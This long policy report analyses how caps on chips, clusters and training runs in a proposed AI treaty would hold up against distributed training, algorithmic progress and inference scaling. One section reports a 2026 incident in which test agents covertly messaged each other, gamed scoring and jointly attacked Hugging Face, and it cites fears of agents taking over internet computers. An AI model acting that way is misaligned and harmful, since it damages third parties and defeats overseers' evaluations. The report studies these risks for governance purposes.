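No measure is rated high against a state, the case that matters most for a treaty. The first row also weakens the case for a link-speed cap. In the simulator, reducing the connection from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s raises the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $13 million to $31 million. The cost reaches billions only at 10 Mbit/s, which is far slower than the average American home connection and 1/2,500 of the speed in MIRI's definition.

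Running a network of many sites leaves financial records and creates potential informants, because someone has to buy the chips, rent the buildings and maintain the machines. A search of one site might also produce evidence that leads to the others. Rahman recommends inspecting the suspected sites at the same time, since the newer training methods can continue after losing a few of them.

Larger training runs are harder to keep secret because they need more sites and more technicians. MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and could not keep all its technicians quiet. By Rahman's figures, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs 34 sites, or perhaps 170 under the memory limit. A government could probably staff that many sites with people it trusts.

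### What this means for the other two caps

A cap on total chip holdings remains almost as effective when training is spread across sites. Splitting a run adds no chips and wastes some of the state's computing power. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP over 100 Mbit/s connections requires about three times as much hardware spending as the same run at one site. A state with 80,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year at one site, but it would need longer to produce an equally good model if it spread the chips across several.

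A run cap also still applies legally when training is spread across sites, because it counts every operation used to train a model, wherever the chips are, but compliance becomes harder to check. The defence ministry with 20,000 H100s could no longer avoid workload inspection by arguing that its site was too small for a run of 10^27 FLOP, and a state could combine hidden chips with unexplained computing time at declared sites.

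Spreading training across sites weakens a cap on cluster size more than it weakens the other limits, and how much depends heavily on the cap's level. If the cap is 10,000 H100s, each cluster can hold a very large model, and the state loses only the work wasted by averaging across clusters. If the cap is 16, each cluster has so little memory that large runs are extremely wasteful, but inspectors have to look for sites small enough to fit in a spare room. A low threshold is still useful for deciding which chips owners must register, but a cluster-size cap can no longer replace counting a state's chips or checking its training runs.

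## How quickly do fixed limits lose their force?

A treaty would state its limits as fixed numbers, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A training run of 10^24 FLOP therefore produces a better model each year. Unless the members keep lowering a cap or slow these efficiency gains, the cap will eventually permit the models it was meant to prevent.

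### Effective compute

Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, although Anson Ho's Epoch AI review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, attributes much of it to better training data. They measure it by how many times less computation newer methods need to reach the same performance. Effective compute is the actual computation multiplied by that number. A developer who uses 10^24 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of a base year has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP.

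If a fixed amount of computation buys g times more each year, a cap of C allows the following after t years:

effective limit = C × g^t

If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and g is 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows after five years what took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. If g is 10, it allows what took 10^29 FLOP. This difference matters because estimates of g vary widely.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

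The most common figure, about 3, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results from 231 models of 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text, and began with a formula that links a model's loss to its size:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues treated newer models as if they had more parameters and data than they did, and estimated how fast these added amounts must have grown to fit the results. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which makes g about 2.8.

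The calculation assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. In the review, Ho calls this assumption clearly false and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Studies of more recent models have mostly found faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale and estimates progress at a factor of 6 a year. The estimate ranges from 1 to 50, depending on which family of models the calculation uses to separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods.

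Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, used a simpler method in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). For each level of test scores, Scher found the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them, and drew a line through them. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold on a weighted average. A critic replied that individual lines ranged from about 1.2-fold to 19,000-fold, so the method could not be reliable. Scher agreed that the exact figures were doubtful and estimated 20-fold overall, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Scher's and the critic's forecasts for the following year were fairly close, at 20-fold and about 13-fold.

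Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments instead of comparing historical models. They combined the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public data of each year, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han expected a lower figure than Ho's because some methods help only in larger runs. They did not test post-training or synthetic data.

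| Source | Evidence | Estimate of g |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined test scores | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60; overall judgement 20 (2 to 200) |
| Patel and Han | Experiments with small runs | 1.57 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement from the whole literature | 10 (2 to 50) |

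The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how little computation developers need to reproduce an ability that some model already has. Catching up is easier than advancing, partly because developers can distil a larger model into a smaller one. One early example kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the computation. Developers under a treaty could still do this with the 50 to 100 models already trained above 10^24 FLOP. But as Ho points out, copying the best existing model does not help anyone surpass it. Scher's rates therefore suggest how soon a capped developer could match the models that existed when the treaty began, and probably overstate how quickly it could surpass them.

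### Would a capped developer benefit?

All these estimates come from a period when the largest runs were growing several-fold a year. If new methods save more computation in large runs than in small ones, some of the measured progress comes from that growth, and a cap would stop that part.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations since 2012. Together, these innovations reduced the compute needed for training by less than 10-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates for methods they had not tested brought the total to less than 100-fold, while Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold reduction over the same period.

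Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the difference to two changes that save more compute as runs get larger. The more important was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to Transformers. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. They calculate that, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the switch reduced the compute needed 352-fold, the better balance 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the 2.6-fold figure into about 9 percent a year.

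Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation might substantially slow algorithmic progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in computing power drives part of that progress.

But none of the proposed run caps is small by the standards of this research. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is almost 80 times the run size at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 352-fold saving. If someone invented a comparable design under the treaty, a developer could gain most of its benefit without exceeding the cap. Progress under a cap might therefore come in slow years and occasional large jumps, which would be harder to plan for than a steady rate.

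*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers under a lasting limit on computation might also adapt by finding methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. The evidence for large-scale gains is also an extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to runs up to a million times larger. The rate for a capped developer is probably lower than Ho's estimate of 10, but nobody has measured it at the size of the proposed caps.

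### How faster chips affect each limit

Faster chips weaken only some kinds of limit, but better algorithms weaken every kind at the same rate, because each operation achieves more, whichever chip performs it.

| How the treaty states the limit | Weakened by better algorithms | Weakened by faster chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips a state may own | Yes | Yes |
| Number of chips in a cluster | Yes | Yes |
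| Total speed, in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents | Yes | No |
| FLOP in a single run | Yes | No |

Suppose a treaty allowed a state 80,000 chips of any type. The state could replace its H100s with B200s, which are about 2.25 times as fast, and finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in a little over five months instead of a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing speed per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. If speed per chip grew at the same rate and g were 3, a cap on the number of chips would lose force 3.9-fold a year. After five years, the state could do work that would have taken about 900 times as many chips at the start. Under a cap on total speed, the figure would be 243 times.

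Caps on holdings and on cluster size should therefore specify total computing speed. Low-communication training weakens a cluster-size cap further, regardless of how the treaty states it.

### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers using fixed limits on speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia needed a licence for any machine above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers needed one for any machine above 2,000.

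Ordinary business computers soon approached these speeds. American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales of now-common machines, and the government raised the limit repeatedly. It reached 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. Congressional auditors also warned that buyers could get around the limit by linking several permitted machines.

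Owners of ordinary chips would also push for a higher limit on AI hardware. The US government could raise its export limit and still keep the fastest machines from its rivals. But the limit in a treaty against dangerous AI would have to fall, because better algorithms reduce the computation required for a dangerous model. It would then cover more and more ordinary computers.

### When a dangerous run becomes too small to find

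Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. A violator willing to spend a year training it needs about 80,000 H100s. If that number falls threefold each year (g = 3), the violator would need only about 9,000 after two years, which is below the roughly 10,000 at which satellites can no longer dependably detect a cluster. The table shows how many years it would take to fall below 10,000 at other values of g.

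| g | Fewer than 10,000 H100s | 16 H100s | One H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 4.6 years | 19 years | 25 years |
| 3 | 1.9 years | 7.8 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 11 months | 3.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 20 | 8 months | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |

If the dangerous size is 10^25 FLOP instead, a year-long run needs only about 800 chips, which is already below the detection limit. Lowering the cap would make the run illegal again, but inspectors would still have to find a smaller cluster.

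In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that controlling AI by limiting computation would probably become infeasible at some point if progress continued, for example once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas chips that have already spread are only difficult to find. Governments that delay an agreement therefore have little chance of undoing the algorithmic progress made in the meantime.

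Koopmanschap and Barten add that secret chip factories would become more practical as the amount of computation needed fell, because a violator could use simpler or fewer chips. But the factories would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters they supplied, so hidden clusters would remain the harder problem.

### The argument over MIRI's number

MIRI chose its low cap partly to leave room for better algorithms. Its paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the team expected an agreement to take effect one or two years later. The paper cites algorithmic progress of 3x a year but notes that newer data suggested a much faster rate. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

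DeepSeek-R1 took only four times as much training compute as the proposed cap allows. If g is 3, a developer could match it within the cap after 15 months, possibly before the treaty took effect. At Scher's rate of 20, this would take less than six months. MIRI accepts this because it aims to prevent superintelligence and does not think models like R1 pose that danger. It says a government worried about unemployment might want a lower cap that prevented any advance on existing models.

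Readers questioned whether the numbers were too high or too low. One thought that superintelligence might be possible with as little as 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. The reader argued that no inspector could enforce a limit that low, so governments should look for a plan that doesn't depend on such a limit.

Another reader thought the limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters was too strict and proposed allowing about 64. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and 64 H100s would need some 50 years to match them, even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms. But with g equal to 3, a tenfold improvement takes only about two years, and after five years 64 H100s could match those runs in less than three years. The proposal would be safe for 50 years only if algorithms almost stopped improving after the first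 tenfold gain. MIRI's own limit also depends heavily on slowing research.

### Lowering the limit over time

A treaty could schedule reductions in the cap. If negotiators expected g to be 3, they would divide the cap by 3 each year, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^22 in a little over four years. The MIRI draft requires no approval for training runs below that size, partly so that hobbyists do not break the rules by accident.

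The right rate of decline is hard to choose in advance. If the true rate were tenfold a year, a cap that fell threefold a year would be about 400 times too high after five years. If it were 1.5-fold, the cap would be 32 times too low, and members would have given up a lot of harmless training. Members would also find a schedule much harder to accept for a holdings cap than for a run cap. A state with 80,000 H100s would have to give up about 71,000 within two years, while a lower run cap would let it keep using all its chips for inference.

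Members could let experts reset the limits as evidence arrived, instead of following a schedule. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for an international AI body, proposed flexible measures for this reason. The MIRI draft would have its technical body reset the limits.

Experts would still have trouble knowing when to act. A method that saves little computing power in a small test may save hundreds of times as much in a large run. By the time the experts had convincing evidence, someone might already have trained the model they wanted to prevent. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could also use its veto to keep the old limit in force while algorithms improve, so delay favours the side that wants a looser limit.

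### Restricting research

The remaining option is to reduce g itself. A cap on computation already reduces it somewhat, because researchers need chips for their experiments, but probably not enough. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced about half of them with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model, GPT-2.

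The operations limit in this comparison covers all of a researcher's experiments together, so it is stricter than a run cap, which allows any number of small experiments. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on eight chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of an H100's. That total is 1/250 of the size at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval. The Transformer, the most valuable innovation in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, would therefore have gone unnoticed under any of the proposed caps.

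A hardware limit can block some research that a run cap cannot. A quarter of the innovations used almost no FLOP, because they made the same calculation run more efficiently, but testing some of them required many chips at once. One of these, ZeRO, a method for training models too large for a single chip's memory, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett's figures could be too low, because they include only published experiments and so omit failed attempts and most of the work at closed companies. They could also be too high, because researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully. The typical innovation is taking more compute over time, and if the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at that level might then slow research noticeably.

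Scher and colleagues would not rely on this, so their draft also bans some research. Its list of approved techniques would keep new methods out of the runs that need a permit. But the list would not apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, so the plan would also depend on secret research not making runs of that size dangerous.

To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that few people can currently make important advances, so other states might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. But those researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified research too. Interviews and employment records also become less useful as AI systems take over more of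 the research, because those systems have no careers to track and can run wherever there are chips.

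## Which dangers remain if only training runs are capped?

A cap on training runs restricts the creation of new models, but most of the harm an AI system could do happens when it is in use. A state could comply fully and still use all its chips to run models it already had or new ones trained just below the limit. The danger depends on how much more capable a model can become with additional computation after training, and on what a state could achieve with many copies of a less capable model.

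### How inference adds to a model's ability

A user can apply more computation to a task by letting the model reason longer, having it make many attempts and keeping the best one, or having several copies work together. All of these produce more tokens, so researchers usually measure the effect by raising the model's token limit.

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured how long a hacking task could be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate fell below 80 percent. For the best models, that length rose from about 2 hours to 14 when they could use up to 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.

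The gains from extra inference vary a lot between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual on a range of tests. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on difficult mathematics and on a broad exam of expert knowledge, but by only 0.3 points on a medical test and on a software engineering test, where the usual token limit was already high. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The returns also diminish. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount, so even modest gains on hard tasks can require very large amounts of inference.

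### Ord's argument and the replies

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that using more compute for inference weakens rules based on the size of training runs. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. A developer could then stay within the strictest proposed cap and match a model at the limit of the loosest.

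Ord relies on an earlier estimate that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more training. At that rate, four tenfold increases would make 10,000 times more inference worth between 81 and 10,000 times more training, so the example is within the range. But Ord notes that performance often stops improving after a few tenfold increases in inference.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a project for a MIRI fellowship, checked the argument against public test scores. A model with a tenth of the training computation needed about 25 times as many tokens to reach the same score on a science test. (The token counts given for this comparison, 1.6 million and 111,300, imply a factor of only 14.) At these rates, making up for a thousandfold difference in training would take between 3,000 and 16,000 times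 as many tokens, which is close to Ord's figure. The disagreement is about whether extra tokens can make up for a difference that large. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period studied, and that models with more training did better at any given number of tokens. However, the data were sparse and did not cover making repeated attempts and selecting the best.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, expect a larger trade-off between inference and training in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times more compute for inference might reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They would treat a model as over the training threshold if its extra inference was equivalent to enough additional training to cross it. They also expect the high cost of each use to discourage developers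 from relying on extra inference.

High inference costs may not remain a barrier for long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase in inference would become affordable after four to six years. However, some of the savings come from training small models to imitate larger ones, and a cap on training runs would limit the supply of larger models.

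Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares two Anthropic models on three tests and attributes 63 to 92 percent of the improvement to longer reasoning and the rest to better performance at equal length. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers the data behind this figure thin. If the figure is roughly right, a run cap would block further reinforcement learning but still allow more inference, which achieves the same gain with a much smaller increase in compute.

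Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon training thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still combine a lot of training with a lot of inference. Ord's suggestions include a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models prepared for heavy inference. MIRI's general limit is already that low.

A treaty could also regulate inference directly. However, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and considered none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, although fifteen build on technology already in commercial use.

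### How many agents could a state run?

An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The number of agents that the example state could run follows from the speed of its million H100s. Chips generating text often wait for data from memory, so 20 percent of peak speed is a more cautious assumption than the 40 percent used for training. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token:

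1,000,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.2 ≈ 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s

2 × 10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 1 billion tokens a second

1 billion ÷ 50 tokens a second per agent = 20 million agents

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI, 2025) gives an estimate of similar scale for a real company. It estimates that OpenAI could deploy tens of millions of digital workers, though only for a narrow set of tasks. The estimate assumes about 480,000 H100-equivalents producing 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The example state, with about twice as many chips, would produce 86 trillion a day.

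A cap on training runs leaves these numbers unchanged. Even under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a model of this size on 1.7 trillion tokens. A tighter cap might increase the number of agents, because smaller models need fewer operations per token. A holdings cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cut all of these numbers tenfold.

| What the chips could do | 1,000,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
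|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Agents at 50 tokens per second | 20 million | 2 million |
| Equivalent number if each task takes 100 times as many tokens | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Attempts per day at a task of 30 million tokens | 2.9 million | 290,000 |
| Tokens per person per day, for 100 million people | 864,000 | 86,400 |

The third row reflects a point Ord makes in favour of inference scaling. If a model becomes capable only by thinking for much longer, its owner can run far fewer copies. A state could use its chips to improve each agent's work or to run more agents, but it cannot use the same token for both.

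The table may understate how many agents newer chips can run. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 systems run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its H200 systems. Faster arithmetic probably explains only part of this gain, and memory and networking much of the rest. A holdings cap measured in H100-equivalents could therefore allow considerably more than two million agents.

### What could the agents be used for?

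The evidence is strongest for cyber operations. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated networks built by AISI, a company's office network that takes 32 steps to break into and an industrial control system that takes seven. A skilled person would need about 20 hours to break into the office network. AISI reports that in 2026 a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both, succeeding in six of ten attempts on the office network and three of ten on the control system.

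No model completed the simulated office network with fewer than 30 million tokens. The example state could make almost three million attempts of that length a day, or about 290,000 under the holdings cap. Real networks are harder targets, since AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But an attacker with this much computing power could try many networks and needs only some of the attempts to succeed. Under either cap, it would still have enough chips to attack any particular network.

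Surveillance can use less capable models, because sorting messages is easier than breaking into a network. A government with 100 million citizens could process 864,000 tokens a day for each of them, far more than anyone says or writes. The holdings cap would still allow 86,400 tokens each, enough to read most people's messages in full. To prevent such surveillance by limiting hardware, a treaty would need a much lower cap.

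AI agents could look for better algorithms, which would make the run cap less effective. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. By Barnett's figures, eight H100s are enough for many algorithmic innovations. If the example state used half its chips for agents and half for experiments, it could run ten million agents alongside 62,500 experiments of that size. Each experiment could run for about five weeks before it reached 10^22 FLOP and needed MIRI's approval. The holdings cap would reduce the number of agents and experiments tenfold.

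It is unclear how much faster research would go with so many agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports tests of an automated research system with one, two, four and eight agents working for up to 72 hours. Performance rose smoothly with the number of agents and the time they worked, and a formula with diminishing returns fitted the results closely. Results from eight agents are a poor guide to how ten million would perform, because ten million might duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments.

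### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research groups METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

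The investigators concluded that the agents together achieved things that probably none of them could have achieved alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI systems to analyse the records, and those systems made errors, so some details of the agents' cooperation are uncertain.

The attack happened while OpenAI was running models it had already trained. A run cap could have prevented it only by stopping OpenAI from training such capable models. A holdings cap would not have helped much either. At the rates in the example, one H100 can support 20 agents, so 1,200 agents would need only about 60 chips. A limit on chips can restrict the size of a group of agents, but a dangerous group could fit within any of the limits discussed here.

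Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as this one could take over computers across the entire internet. His scenario involves better models as well as many agents, so it is also a reason to slow training.

### When inference becomes training

Inference also helps produce the next model, most directly when a model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about four to one between inference and training, and predicts that inference's share will grow. The attempts made during reinforcement learning can be counted toward a cap on training runs.

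Training data that a developer generates and stores is a bigger loophole. A developer could train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens within a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The example state could generate 100 times that much text in 19 days and keep only the best 1%. Generating the text would take about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 300 times the cap, but none of it would count toward the cap under Erben and colleagues' rules. With 100,000 H100s, the same work would take more than six months.

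The developer could then repeat the process with the improved model. Ord bases this idea on AlphaGo Zero. The system searched through possible moves to play better than it could without searching, trained itself to choose those better moves directly, and then searched again using its improved judgment of moves. After 40 days it was far stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and it could play at professional strength even without searching.

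Nobody has shown that repeating these steps would improve a language model as much. An essay or a research plan is harder to score than a game of Go, which has a clear winner, and Ord warns that progress might stop after a few rounds. Ruiloba Portilla nevertheless takes the possibility of such improvement more seriously than Ord's first argument, because the cost of generating good training data is falling quickly. Aguirre's broader definition of a run would cover such data, but only if inspectors could trace where a state's inference outputs went.

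### When can quantity replace quality?

Defenders of a run cap can reply that it still limits how good each copy of a model is, and that a million mediocre researchers do not add up to one excellent one. Whether more copies can make up for lower quality depends on the task. If a state has many separate tasks that its models can already do, such as reading messages or testing networks for known weaknesses, twice as many copies can do roughly twice as much.

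For a single hard problem, running more agents helps mainly when software can recognise a good answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested this with a 27-billion-parameter model on automatically scored tasks. They ran teams of ten agents that shared notes, and kept the best team's result. At equal cost, the teams beat OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. When the task was to write a computer-checked proof, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100, while the best of ten teams scored 55. Making one team larger worked less well, and a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where they tried it.

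Wang and colleagues explain these results with a simple formula for the best of N independent attempts, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve:

expected best score ≈ μ + σ × √(2 × ln N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt and σ is the standard deviation, or how much attempts vary. The best of 20 million attempts would be about 5.8 standard deviations above average, and the best of two million would be about 5.4. Cutting a state's chips tenfold would therefore hardly affect its best result on one problem, but the state could work on only a tenth as many separate problems. A better model raises the average and so improves every attempt. These figures show the general pattern and not exact amounts, because they go far beyond the 100 agents in the experiments and the formula's predictions of whether teams would win were correct for only 9 of the 12 tasks.

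More capable models also make better use of extra inference. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. McFadyen and colleagues report that in the simulated office network, the older Sonnet 4.5 plateaued at a low level, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. In tests of models that direct other agents, *SwarmBench* (2026) found that the time saved depended on how well the lead model organised the work, not on how many agents ran at once. So a run cap does limit what large numbers of agents can achieve, especially on long tasks that need planning.

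But the cap can only hold model quality at the level states have already reached. If it took effect now and let existing models stay in use, as the MIRI draft would, the United States would keep models that can complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. Other states could use models with downloadable weights. In AISI's cyber tests, these were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in 2025. The gap was smaller in a later comparison, but AISI cautions that downloadable models may take longer to match the most recent advances.

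## What would each limit cost inference, science and defence?

How much work a limit would disrupt depends on what the chips would otherwise be used for. A leading AI developer uses its chips for inference, for research (experiments, trial models and generating training data), and for the final training runs that produce the models it releases. A high cap on individual training runs would affect little besides those final runs, which take up a small share of the chips' time. A cap on chip holdings could reduce all three uses, as well as the work of scientists and defence ministries.

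### How developers divide their chips

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on final training runs, the ones that produced their released models. These runs took 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

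Epoch AI puts inference at about 40 percent of OpenAI's computation. It also estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, which gives the same share. Together, these estimates give a rough breakdown for a leading developer, although they mix companies and years.

| Use | Approximate share of spending on computation |
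|---|---|
| Final training runs | 6 to 14% |
| Other research | 46 to 54% |
| Inference | 40% |

The breakdown may have changed since then, because spending has grown fast. Anthropic's stock-market filing lists $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts compute spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. Neither figure separates training from inference.

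Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to cloud customers, smaller developers, and the systems that choose which posts and ads people see. If the breakdown above holds for all five developers, their final training runs used less than 7 percent of the world's AI computing power.

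The size of individual runs also suggests a small share. The largest run of known size, which produced xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation at the end of 2025. At 40 percent of peak speed, they could have completed that run in 22 hours.

Most chips could therefore continue their present work under a cap of 10^27 FLOP. The MIRI draft would affect much more of that work because it requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could together perform 10^22 operations in 15 seconds. Many of its larger experiments would presumably need approval, though no company has published the sizes of its experiments.

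A run cap would also give developers less reason to do research, since they run many experiments to prepare for larger models. They could use the spare chips for inference, and a developer that moved all its research chips could serve about two and a half times as many requests. Customers would probably want the extra capacity, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

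### What a holdings cap would take from users

The effect of a holdings cap depends on whether it reduces existing stocks or only stops them from growing. A cap of 80,000 H100-equivalents for the whole United States, which would make a 10^27 FLOP run take a year, would reduce them drastically. If 40 percent of OpenAI's chips were serving users at the end of 2025, the company was using about 680,000 H100-equivalents for inference, more than eight times the cap.

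OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. With the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier inference example, 80,000 H100s could generate about 80 million tokens a second, or about 5,800 tokens a day for each of those users if the chips did nothing else. That is enough for several chatbot answers, but an agent generating 50 tokens a second would use it up in about two minutes. A smaller model could give each user more tokens, but the quality would be somewhat lower.

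The owners would also lose most of their investment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. A site of that size could power roughly a million H100s, so a cap of 80,000 would leave more than nine tenths of its capacity unused. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and that even this was not enough to meet demand.

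A freeze at existing levels would be much less disruptive at first. But the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, a year into a freeze, users would have about a third of the capacity they would otherwise have had. Companies were already rationing access in April 2026. Tech Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI had closed its video generator Sora partly to free up chips, and that Anthropic had restricted use during busy hours.

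Better software and newer hardware would reduce the effect of a freeze. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of this gain probably came from faster memory in newer chips, so owners would get all of it only if the treaty let them replace old chips.

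### Serving large models from small clusters

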